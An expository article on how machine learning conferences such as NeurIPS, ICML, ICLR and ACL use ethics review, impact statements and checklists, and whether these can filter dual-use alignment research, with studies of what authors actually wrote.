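# Conference ethics review and broader impact statements as a filter for dual-use machine learning papers

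## Conference review, dual-use research and alignment methods

Conference ethics review is the part of peer review that weighs the harm a submitted paper could do, separately from whether the paper is correct and new. Since 2020, the main machine learning conferences have asked authors to write about the effects of their work on society, at first in a broader impact statement (a passage on possible good and bad effects) and later through a checklist. They also let technical reviewers put an ethics flag on a worrying paper, which sends it to ethics reviewers, whom the organisers recruit to comment only on ethical issues. The best-documented case is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

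It is unclear whether conference ethics review can filter out dangerous research. The question is harder for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. A conference would have to distinguish alignment papers that mainly lower the risk of catastrophe from those that give any developer, including a censoring government, firmer control over what a model says.

### Why conferences matter, and who decides

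Machine learning researchers build their careers mainly at a handful of annual conferences that publish full peer-reviewed papers, rather than in journals as in most sciences. Machine learning journals review papers all year round, but the conferences get more attention, and NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting so that more people see them. Work also moves quickly from these conferences into products. In Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, described "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life, because industry laboratories write many of the papers and a start-up can pick up the open-source code.

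NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, up from 9,467 in 2020. The chairs accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, just under a quarter, with the help of 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs.

Review is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities. Several reviewers score each paper and write comments, and the authors reply. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a set of papers (about thirteen each in 2025, on the figures above), leads the discussion and recommends a decision. A senior area chair checks that the area chairs are applying similar standards. The program chairs run the selection and make the final decisions. In practice, area chairs hold much of the power. The organisers told them in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*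 (2026) that their judgment "largely determines our program", and in 2025 the program chairs often followed an area chair who argued strongly for a paper that reviewers disliked. The program chairs also rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair produced evidence of a flaw that the reviewers had missed.

Under the NeurIPS 2026 main-track handbook, ethics reviewers send comments to the reviewers, the area chair and the authors, but they cannot reject a paper. Only the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, and the organisers reserve that for extreme cases.

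NeurIPS also lets authors post a paper publicly under their own names before or during review, which limits how well review can work as a filter. By the time a reviewer starts to worry about a method, anyone who wanted it may already have it. Rejection then denies the paper the conference's endorsement and audience, but the method stays public.

### Dual-use research and alignment methods

Research is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. Drug discovery is one example, and the reading list attached to the NeurIPS conference's code of ethics includes a paper on it. A chemist trains a model to predict how toxic molecules are so that they can discard the poisonous candidates. Someone who wants a poison can use the same model to find those molecules and keep them.

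An alignment method is a technique for making a model behave as some person or text specifies, whether or not the specification is good. Training on human preferences, a widely used alignment method, shows why this matters. Its standard form has three steps.

First, the developer collects prompts, has the model write two answers to each, and pays people to mark the better answer according to a set of written instructions. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a program *r* that gives every answer a score. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y₁* and rejected answer *y₂*, the fitting procedure minimises

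−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y₁*) − *r*(*x*, *y₂*) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the score of the preferred answer rises above the score of the other, so the reward model comes to imitate the labellers' choices. Third, the developer adjusts the language model π so that it maximises

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over the answers *y* that it writes. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point π₀, and β sets the price of drifting. The result is a model that writes what the labellers would have preferred while keeping most of its earlier fluency.

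Suppose one developer includes prompts that ask how to make a nerve agent and instructs the labellers to prefer refusals. A second developer, working under a government that punishes dissent, does the same with prompts that ask for criticism of the head of state. After training, each model declines the requests its developer targeted. Both developers ran the same code and minimised the same formula. They used different prompts and labelling instructions, which a paper on the method does not need to include.

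Preference training is a general steerability method because it can align a model with whatever behaviour the developer chooses. Improvements to it are therefore general too. A technique that produces the same obedience from half as many comparisons would halve labelling costs both for a developer training a model to refuse nerve-agent requests and for one training a model to refuse political requests. Making it harder for users to talk a model out of refusing would likewise strengthen both kinds of refusal.

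Catastrophe-specific safety research targets a particular severe danger, for example by removing knowledge of weapons from a model. Researchers choose a body of hazardous knowledge, then train the model until it does badly on questions about that subject and about as well as before on everything else. A model that cannot explain how to culture a pathogen is of little use to a censor, but the removal technique might be more useful, since it could also be used to remove knowledge of a massacre. A single paper can therefore contain both catastrophe-specific work and a method with wider uses.

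Alignment methods also fit awkwardly into the usual picture of dual use. Someone who wants to make a poison has to run a chemist's model against its purpose, whereas a developer who uses preference training to make a model censor is using the method as its inventors intended, to get the behaviour the developer wants. The objection is to who is asking and what they are asking for. A reviewer who looks for misuse in the sense of a departure from the technique's intended function will therefore not find it.

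### Where conference ethics review came from

The push for broader impact statements began with a proposal unrelated to alignment. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) argued that computing researchers habitually advertise the benefits of their work and omit the harms, as if doctors wrote about what a treatment cures but never about its side effects. The text, which has twelve authors, first appeared in March 2018 on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers use their existing gatekeeping power to make every paper discuss its reasonably foreseeable negative effects alongside the positive ones, with evidence for both. As a first, lenient threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that papers address any relevant harm that had received significant media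 coverage. Reviewers could apply the proposal immediately, without a committee's approval.

What the group wanted to happen to harmful papers is easy to misremember. A paper that left out its negative effects would face rejection, for misrepresenting its impact. A paper that disclosed them, and that authors and reviewers agreed would do more harm than good, should still appear. Hecht and colleagues wanted the pressure in that case to fall on the researcher, through hiring, tenure and promotion, much as it falls on a plagiarist. (They were harsher on grant proposals, where taxpayers would be paying for their own injury.)

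They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. They answered that many authors already accept this uncertainty when they justify their work by the good it will do. They also thought researchers could predict a significant portion of a technology's uses with reasonable certainty, and wrote that the threat of self-driving vehicles to jobs had been obvious many years earlier. Such prediction seems feasible for applied work, such as a robot that replaces home carers (another of their examples), but it is much harder for a general technique with hundreds of possible applications. They also expected boilerplate statements, but thought even these would be better than none.

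In Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), several researchers attributed the timing to both worry about advances in AI and shock at the 2016 American election. Particular papers then increased the concern. Microsoft and Beihang University researchers built a system that generates fake reader comments on news stories, and a Harrisburg University team built a tool to predict from a person's face whether they would commit a crime. Quartz cited both as background to the new standards of 2020. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) noted in their outline for a NeurIPS workshop, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, that some of the research that caused concern had appeared at NeurIPS itself.

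In February 2020 the NeurIPS organisers announced that every submission must include a broader impact statement. They also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, as Ofer recorded in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020). The policy nearly reversed the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, which would have rejected papers that failed to disclose potential harms but published harmful papers that disclosed them. NeurIPS could reject a paper for being harmful, but promised not to reject one solely over its statement.

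Researchers immediately disagreed about the NeurIPS broader impact requirement. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto predicted that the requirement would trivialise important issues. Joe Redmon, who had created a popular object-detection system and then left computer vision because of how it might be used, said that almost no facial recognition research would get published if researchers took its broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the rule as a way to make researchers more reflective. The organisers had not decided whether the requirement should stop some papers from being published, as Redmon imagined, or only prompt researchers to think, as Raji did.

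### Three aims of ethics review

One of the main complaints in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) was that the organisers had never explained the precise purpose of the statements, so nobody could check whether the statements served it. Ethics review can have at least three aims. It can prompt researchers to reflect on what their work might do, or it can stop publication. It can also improve papers by getting authors to add a warning, drop a tainted dataset or restrict a release.

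Filtering papers and educating authors call for different procedures. In 2020 the NeurIPS program chairs sent a flagged paper to ethics experts only if it also had strong technical reviews. This suits a filter, because ethics review of papers that will be rejected anyway would waste scarce expertise. Prunkl and colleagues report that, of the 13 papers sent to the experts, the chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. In 2021 the organisers assigned ethics reviewers to flagged papers regardless of their chances of acceptance, because they thought any author could learn from the comments. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes these reviews as "educational, not prohibitive".

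The 2021 outcomes match the stated purpose. Out of 9,122 submissions, the chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one on ethical grounds, but this is a doubtful example of stopping publication, because the chairs had concluded that the authors could not make the required changes before the final deadline. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) similarly describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. It reserves rejection for rare and gross violations, and notes that in past cases the organisers invited the rejected authors to revise and resubmit.

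Using impact statements to filter out dangerous papers can also conflict with using them to encourage reflection. Reflection depends on candour, so NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms. If those disclosures became grounds for rejection, authors would have good reason to disclose less, and the filter would catch only papers whose authors were still candid.

The preference-training paper can easily meet the first aim, since its authors can foresee the censoring government and write a sentence about it. The second is harder because they could not cut what the harmful use requires and still have a contribution. A reviewer can ask for a fuller discussion, or for limits on the release of a trained model, but the formula would still be in the paper. Only the third aim would sort alignment papers by who gains power from them. To pursue it, the chairs would have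 to judge a method by its likely users, in many cases after those users had downloaded the preprint. The chairs would still control the credit that researchers get for the work, which is where Hecht and colleagues had wanted to apply pressure.

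## What conferences ask authors to disclose

### The 2020 statement

The broader impact requirement was one of eight listed changes to the review process. NeurIPS's 2020 *Call For Papers* required authors to write a statement on the ethical aspects of their work and its possible effects on society, both good and bad. The statement went on extra pages after the eight pages of content, so it did not reduce the space for results.

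The organisers then relaxed the rule in an FAQ for authors. NeurIPS (2020) let authors write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. For theoretical papers, the FAQ suggested stating that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, it provided a template with blanks for a benefit, a harm and the result of a system failure.

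This opt-out let authors skip the discussion both for a proof about how fast an algorithm converges, which may have no traceable effect on society, and for a general method, which may have hundreds of effects but no single application that stands out.

The call and the answers also gave authors different impressions of the stakes. In the call, the organisers reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, such as work that introduces or worsens unfair bias or whose main purpose is to hurt people. They promised in the answers not to reject a paper solely over its statement, but added that reviewers would check whether the authors had addressed the subject adequately. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, gave VentureBeat a stricter account, in which a flagged paper also needed a positive assessment from ethics experts.

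The chairs could reject a paper for what it did, but not merely because its author had written a poor statement. This rule offered little protection to an author who described a harmful use in detail, since the description gave reviewers a reason to flag the paper. Authors also could not look up what the ethics experts would object to. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that no public guidelines had existed. The organisers had shared some with the 2020 ethics reviewers only.

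### From statement to checklist

In 2021 new NeurIPS program chairs replaced the required broader impact statement with the paper checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they had read authors' responses to a survey about the 2020 conference, listened to the talks at its broader impacts workshop and consulted researchers who had thought hard about the subject. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs extended the format of the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility checklist to cover limitations, research ethics and harm to society.

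The chairs put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see the questions early. Most of the questions were about disclosure, such as whether the authors had described the limitations of their work. Authors could answer "no" to some of these without risking rejection for it.

Authors no longer had to write a separate section on broader impacts. They could discuss negative effects wherever these fitted best, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The chairs encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space, but authors could instead add another experiment, which would probably do more for the paper's scores. NeurIPS kept these rules, including the nine-page limit, in 2026.

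### The code of ethics

Authors had no public criteria in 2020, and NeurIPS introduced them in stages. A committee of AI ethics researchers, legal scholars and machine learning researchers drafted the 2021 guidelines. NeurIPS released the first draft of a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and adopted the code in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023), who chaired the code's committee, described it in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* as an initial version that they would revise as new uses of machine learning appeared. The code covers the conduct of research and its effects on society and the environment, while a separate code of conduct covers plagiarism and fraud.

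Much of the code concerns people and data. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate. They should ask for consent before building a dataset from people's data, or explain why they could not, and they should stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. A reviewer can check most of these duties against the paper. The part on societal consequences is looser. It lists eight areas of concern, including safety, surveillance and deception, and in most of them researchers need only consider a harm or communicate about it.

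NeurIPS has a few firmer rules. It does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds upon or facilitates illegal activity. The organisers also "strongly discourage" work that someone could use to deny people their rights, including free speech, privacy, health, liberty, security, legal personhood, and freedom of conscience or religion.

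Unlike the weapons rule, which depends on the purpose of the research, the human-rights clause depends on what somebody could do with it, which makes the clause very broad. Speech recognition can help a state listen to phone calls, and machine translation can help it read a minority's messages. The organisers could hardly reject everything the clause describes, which may be why they discourage such work rather than ban it. The code contains no guidance on how much this discouragement should count in a decision.

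The ban on illegal activity does not cover a model that suppresses criticism of the government in a country whose law requires that suppression. The code does require additional information from authors who could not comply with a law because of human rights violations, and it lists freedom of expression as an example. As written, however, that provision places no duty on authors who obeyed a repressive law.

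NeurIPS may reject work that violates the code. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS adds that it may investigate a violation after the conference, and that penalties may include revoking a paper's publication status and informing the home institutions of "the colluding parties". That last phrase closely matches the handbook's penalty for authors and reviewers who secretly cooperate, so the organisers may have had ordinary cheating in mind when they drafted these penalties.

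### The 2026 checklist

The NeurIPS 2026 checklist has sixteen items, and the organisers reject a paper without review if it omits the checklist. Authors answer each item with Yes, No or N/A and add a justification of a sentence or two. N/A means either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final version of the checklist with the paper. In 2021 the justifications were optional, and authors could choose whether to include the checklist with an accepted paper.

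The organisers generally prefer a Yes, but they accept a No with a proper justification. In general, neither No nor N/A is a ground for rejection. For the three items closest to dual use, the answers have more particular meanings:

| Item | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | The research conforms to the code "in every respect" | Special circumstances require a deviation, which the authors explain | The authors have not reviewed the code |
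| Broader impacts | The paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society | The paper does not address these effects, and the authors explain why | The work has no societal impact, and the authors explain why |
| Safeguards | The paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse | The paper does not describe them, and the authors give a justification | The paper poses no such risk |

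A Yes on the code of ethics question is hard to interpret when the code discourages the work but does not forbid it. An author whose method could help deny people free speech might reasonably give either answer. A Yes on the broader impacts question means only that the paper discusses them, and an author can answer Yes even if the paper describes a very serious harm.

The guidance on broader impacts is more thorough than the answers authors give. Under the guidance, authors should consider harm from technology that works correctly when used as intended, from technology that gives wrong results when used as intended, and from misuse. The first category includes a developer training a model to censor. Authors could also discuss ways to reduce the harm, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring its misuse. Oddly, the suggestions include making machine learning more efficient and accessible,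 which would also help people with bad intentions.

The NeurIPS safeguards item covers pre-trained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. For risky models, NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for "a best faith effort". The item does not apply to an algorithm that a paper describes in words and formulas, because such an algorithm is neither data nor a model.

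### The direct-path test

NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no tie to a particular application, but authors should still point out any negative application to which their work leads directly. The conference gives the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Authors may legitimately point out that an improvement in the quality of generative models could help someone make deepfakes for disinformation, but they need not mention that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could let people train deepfake models faster.

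An optimisation algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network during training so that the network makes fewer errors. Someone who wants to make deepfakes and has only a better optimisation algorithm still has to choose a type of model, collect images and train the model on them. They would have much less left to do if they had a better image generator. The same optimisation algorithm might also speed up the training of a model that reads medical scans.

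The checklist does not define "direct", and its two examples differ in two ways. The optimisation algorithm is further from the harm, since a person has to do more work to cause it, and it is also less specific to that harm. Some methods are close to a harmful use but not specific to it, such as a technique that makes any language model obey its developer more reliably. The examples do not settle whether authors who present such a technique have to mention censorship.

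Without the exemption for generic algorithms, every paper on optimisation could include the same paragraph about deepfakes, and readers would learn nothing from it about the paper itself. But the exemption ignores the size of the harm. An algorithm that slightly speeds up a thousand harmful projects could do more damage than a narrow tool that makes one of them easy.

The exemption applies even to foreseeable harms. The organisers' own example is that faster training would help people who make deepfakes, and authors do not have to mention this. The 2020 opt-out for general work applied only when authors foresaw no particular application, so the current rule requires less disclosure on this point.

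NeurIPS gives reviewers different guidance. In a note on ethical concerns in its 2026 handbook, it lists two examples of a clear concern that needs no expert advice: a paper on increasing the lethality of autonomous weapons, and a paper "that fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". The note makes no exception for general methods. It lets reviewers decide whether to ask for a revision or to reject the paper and encourage its authors to submit elsewhere. So if an author relies on the checklist's exemption and doesn't discuss dual-use implications, a reviewer could still treat the omission as an ethical failing.

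### The duty to be reproducible

NeurIPS puts more pressure on authors to make their results reproducible than to discuss broader impacts. One checklist item covers whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main experimental results. For a paper with experiments, NeurIPS warns that a No "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The item on broader impacts has no such warning. An author who leaves out part of a method for fear of misuse may therefore face more objections from reviewers than one who publishes the whole method and says nothing about harm.

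What authors must provide depends on what they contribute. If the contribution is mainly a new algorithm, the paper "should make it clear how to reproduce that algorithm". For a new model, authors can provide access or a way to rebuild it, and they may limit access to a closed model, for example to registered users. They do not have to release code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for omitting it, unless the code is central to the contribution. These concessions help researchers who worry about releasing a dangerous model but do little for those who worry about an algorithm, because a competent engineer can rebuild an algorithm from a clear description.

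The NeurIPS code of ethics lists openness among its measures for reducing harm. It recommends that authors who release their materials make code, model weights and training settings accessible so that outsiders can examine them, but it also advises restricting models with a high risk of misuse. Openness reduces harm when outsiders can find a fault and somebody can fix it. NeurIPS accordingly requires authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. But outsiders have no fault to find when a government harms its own citizens with a technique that works as intended.

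The crowdsourcing item, where authors state whether the paper includes the full instructions they gave to participants, bears more closely on purpose. If a preference-training paper's authors hired their own labellers and included the instructions, readers could see which answers the labellers were told to prefer. This would show what behaviour the authors chose, though not what later users of the method will choose.

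### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) stayed closer to the 2020 NeurIPS rule. For 2026, it required an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit. If the consequences of the work are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning", authors may copy a stock statement from the call for papers that there are many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warn that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review, which gives authors whose work is risky some reason to write their own.

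In 2024 ICML based its guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and also referred to "a direct path to negative applications". ICML's current *Research Ethics* guidelines instead ask authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, but do not require them to comprehensively address risks from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". This exemption does not clearly cover a harmful use that is easy to foresee, even if the method is general. On this reading, ICML asks more than NeurIPS does of authors who present general methods, although they can easily avoid the extra disclosure by using the stock statement.

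ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies, and lists the practices the law bans. The list includes scoring people on their social behaviour and inferring their political opinions from biometric data, but not training a chatbot to suppress political speech.

For its 2027 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires a statement on the use of AI tools but only recommends an ethics statement, of at most one page, for papers that raise questions under its code of ethics. All authors must read the code and acknowledge it when they submit. ICLR also makes every submission public under its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn papers, so a rejected paper's method remains available on the conference's review site.

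The ICLR code, which the organisers last reviewed in August 2020, sets out principles that authors should not read as "prescriptive". Authors should discuss wider impacts "whenever necessary". ICLR also wants researchers to present their methods reproducibly and to avoid creating technologies that "disenfranchise or oppress people", which is close to the NeurIPS human-rights clause. The conference reserves the right to reject work at any point if it violates the code.

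The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language technology research, share a review system called ACL Rolling Review. Its checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, but its version of the direct-path test is softer and broader. It encourages authors to discuss risks whenever they see a path, direct or indirect, from their work to an application, good or bad, and it has no exemption for generic algorithms. Authors should also consider whether their research benefits some stakeholders while harming others, which comes closer than anything in the NeurIPS checklist to addressing who gains power from a method. Answering "no" to a question is not grounds for rejection, but the organisers reject papers without review if authors systematically fail to point to relevant sections or justify their answers.

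The organisers have always used authors' answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist during review. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that they would also publish the checklists of papers accepted at that year's Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) and at later ACL conferences. They hoped that authors would think more carefully about their answers if colleagues could read them. Publication also lets outsiders compare an author's answer about risks with the discussion in the paper.

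## What authors wrote in their impact statements

NeurIPS required broader impact statements for only one year, but it published them with the accepted papers, and several groups of researchers have since studied them. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and analysed them by computer. This gave them figures for the whole conference, but they had to guess at meaning from word counts. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300, covering about a sixth of the papers, and sorted the contents by theme. Reading the statements let them follow what each author was arguing.

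Both groups used the final versions of accepted papers, but a filter has to work with the submitted versions, whose impact statements were probably somewhat worse. According to the program chairs, quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, about 9% of submissions had no impact section, and most had one of about 100 words. After acceptance, authors had to add a missing section before publication and could expand a thin one.

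### Length and effort

Authors had unlimited space, but the average statement in the 2020 proceedings was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, some of whose authors contributed mainly by analysing issues such as misuse, fairness and energy use.

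Ashurst and colleagues also counted the papers whose authors in effect declined to write a statement, as the rules allowed for theoretical or very general work. They assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs, including 45 of the 74 with ambiguous statements. The rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous cases as opt-outs, and about 11% if they had counted all of them.

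The differences between subject areas were much larger:

| Primary subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theory papers had a statement of some kind, although the organisers had told theorists they could skip it. This is one of the more encouraging results, but the 60-word rule is generous, because a 61-word statement about the algorithm's usefulness counted as engaging with the task.

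The length of a statement is also a poor measure of how much care went into it. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States, and 135 words in papers whose authors all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to AI ethics may differ between the two countries, but also that fluent English speakers find it easier to write a long discussion in English.

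The main evidence of how much effort went into the statements is a small survey, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), which collected 50 anonymous responses through email lists, Slack channels and social media. About three quarters of respondents had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of these had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from outside the author team.

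Submitters may have thought two hours was plenty because more than 75% believed that the conference had not taken the statements into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Even so, 43% were confident or very confident that their statement was adequate. Most of those who had spent under an hour had their papers accepted, but with so few respondents, this is weak evidence about whether effort mattered.

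Respondents disagreed about the exercise. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called it a burden on overworked researchers, while some supporters thought the most valuable part was having to think about the question. Fifty-six percent said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement. People with strong feelings about a new rule are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the thousands of authors who submitted that year. The complaint about unclear assessment is easier to trust because the conference's published guidance was so brief.

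### Which effects authors discussed

Nanayakkara and colleagues drew their themes from the statements rather than from a preset list of harms. The lead author read the statements in random order and grouped similar passages, and the three authors met regularly to check the groupings. They stopped at 300 statements because new ones were adding little, then went back and counted the themes. The percentages therefore depend a good deal on one reader's judgment.

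Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of the statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). The environment appeared in 10% of statements, and employment and fake or misleading media appeared in 6% each.

Several of these themes are closer to technical virtues than to effects on society. Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself, without explaining who would benefit. The figure for bias includes both discrimination against groups of people and statistical bias, meaning systematic error in an estimate. In some statements, it is unclear which the author meant. One group of authors warned, without elaborating, that a failure of their method for cleaning up noisy images could cause "biases or failures" in later applications.

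Ashurst and colleagues counted words across the 1,898 statements and found similar priorities. "Privacy" occurred 403 times, "fairness" 243, "safety" 202, "malicious" 113 and "surveillance" 79. Their lists of the most frequent societal terms include no word for censorship or political repression, though individual authors may have raised these subjects.

In 64% of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, authors indicated who might be affected. This count includes people who would benefit as well as those who might be harmed. Authors often named only a field, such as healthcare. Some were more specific and mentioned people with aphasia, or artists who produce visual effects by hand and might lose work. Many of the people they named were other researchers. Authors discussed when effects might occur in only 10% of statements, and rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects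 from long-term ones.

Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a wide range of specificity in how authors wrote about harms, though they did not count how many harms were specific. Some authors worked through a case in detail, such as the use of their method in parole decisions, while others wrote that the consequences would depend on the application. Between these extremes are warnings that are true but apply to a whole field. One paper's authors ended an otherwise favourable statement by noting that any reinforcement learning method (one that trains a system by trial and error), including their own, might have military uses.

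Theorists split almost evenly over whether their work had consequences to discuss. In 9% of all statements, they wrote that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 10%, they acknowledged that the work was theoretical but still described indirect or possible effects. For example, one group expected its results to help others design tools that prevent leaks of private information. Theorists in both categories did the same sort of mathematics, so the willingness to consider such effects seems to have depended on the people as well as the subject.

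### Positive and negative wording

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. They took synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and counted how often each set appeared without a negation. On average, each statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", along with 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation".

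They call these counts "a crude proxy". A sentence saying that a method could help doctors find tumours earlier describes a benefit, but it adds nothing to the positive count because it contains no synonym of "positive". A sentence about helping the police track protesters could likewise add nothing to the negative count. The method also ignores severity, giving a slow program the same weight as a death. Some of the counted words may have come from the NeurIPS call for papers, which told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, and others from technical phrases such as "false negative".

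People who read the statements saw a similar tilt towards benefits. Nanayakkara and colleagues found some that discussed only benefits and others that discussed benefits at length before a brief caveat. A few authors denied any harm, including one group who wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Nobody has counted how often these patterns occur, so the tilt is plausible but not well measured.

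Authors may have emphasized benefits out of habit, because some funding bodies also require a statement of "broader impacts" that often focuses on the good the research will do. They may also prefer to discuss risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's. Almost 39% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that employers may have influenced the statements, but do not test this.

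### Who authors held responsible

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) covers the statements in 35 accepted papers that were available as preprints before the proceedings appeared. It lists worrying and encouraging patterns with quotations, which can show that a pattern existed, but gives no frequencies to show how common it was.

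Some authors treated the adoption of their technology as a benefit in itself, and obstacles to it as the harm. Others considered only harms related to war, government or mass disaster. Authors tended to attribute bad intentions to users and never to developers. One group, for instance, wrote that the effects of its work would depend on "the motivation of the users".

Boyarskaya and colleagues also found that researchers often presumed general-purpose algorithms to be neutral. They objected that people usually develop even a generic tool with some purpose in mind, and that it may work badly elsewhere. They gave the example of software for judging whether a product review is favourable, which others later used to predict whether people were suicidal. This is a good argument against calling such a tool neutral, but it covers only harm from a tool that performs poorly in a new setting, not harm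 from a general method that works equally well for everyone who uses it.

Some authors wrote more careful statements. They considered effects on several groups of people, admitted what they could not foresee, or pointed out that a proposed safeguard had its own risks.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found similar habits in 231 statements from NeurIPS 2021. In 14% of them, authors wrote about "malicious", "adversarial" or "nefarious" users, and in 18% they warned about using the method outside the conditions it was designed for. Authors often left the problem to practitioners, telling them to take "care" or use "caution" without explaining how.

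Authors also commonly argued that their paper had the same problems as every other paper in its area and added no new ones. One team wrote this about clustering, the sorting of data into groups, which can raise privacy and fairness issues whichever algorithm is used. Nanayakkara and colleagues had found the same defence in 2020 in a paper whose authors thought misuse was unlikely because they had only improved an existing capability.

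The argument has some force, since stopping a paper that makes a widely available technique 3% more accurate would prevent very little. But small improvements can add up to a large gain in capability, and each paper's authors can truthfully make the same argument. The argument is also convenient for researchers who work on general methods, since almost all of their papers improve on earlier ones.

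### What changed in 2021

After the checklist replaced the required statement, Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021, including their appendices, for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact". They found discussions of impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, every accepted paper had an impact section, and about 90% showed some attempt to fill it in.

The drop is large, but the search may exaggerate it, because a program looking for five phrases will miss discussions of surveillance that use none of them. To check for this, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers the program had passed over and found no missed discussions. But even if the program had missed a discussion in one in five of those 1,566 papers, a sample of 12 would have about a 7% chance of containing none of them. The true share of papers with a discussion would then have been around 46%,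 so the drop would still be steep.

Discussions in the main text also became shorter, with a median of 113 words. The two years are hard to compare in other ways, because the 2021 authors had chosen to write something and the organisers had asked them to concentrate on harm. Still, 36% of the 2021 statements covered benefits, usually alongside harms. Authors wrote in 7.8% of them that theoretical work had no societal impact.

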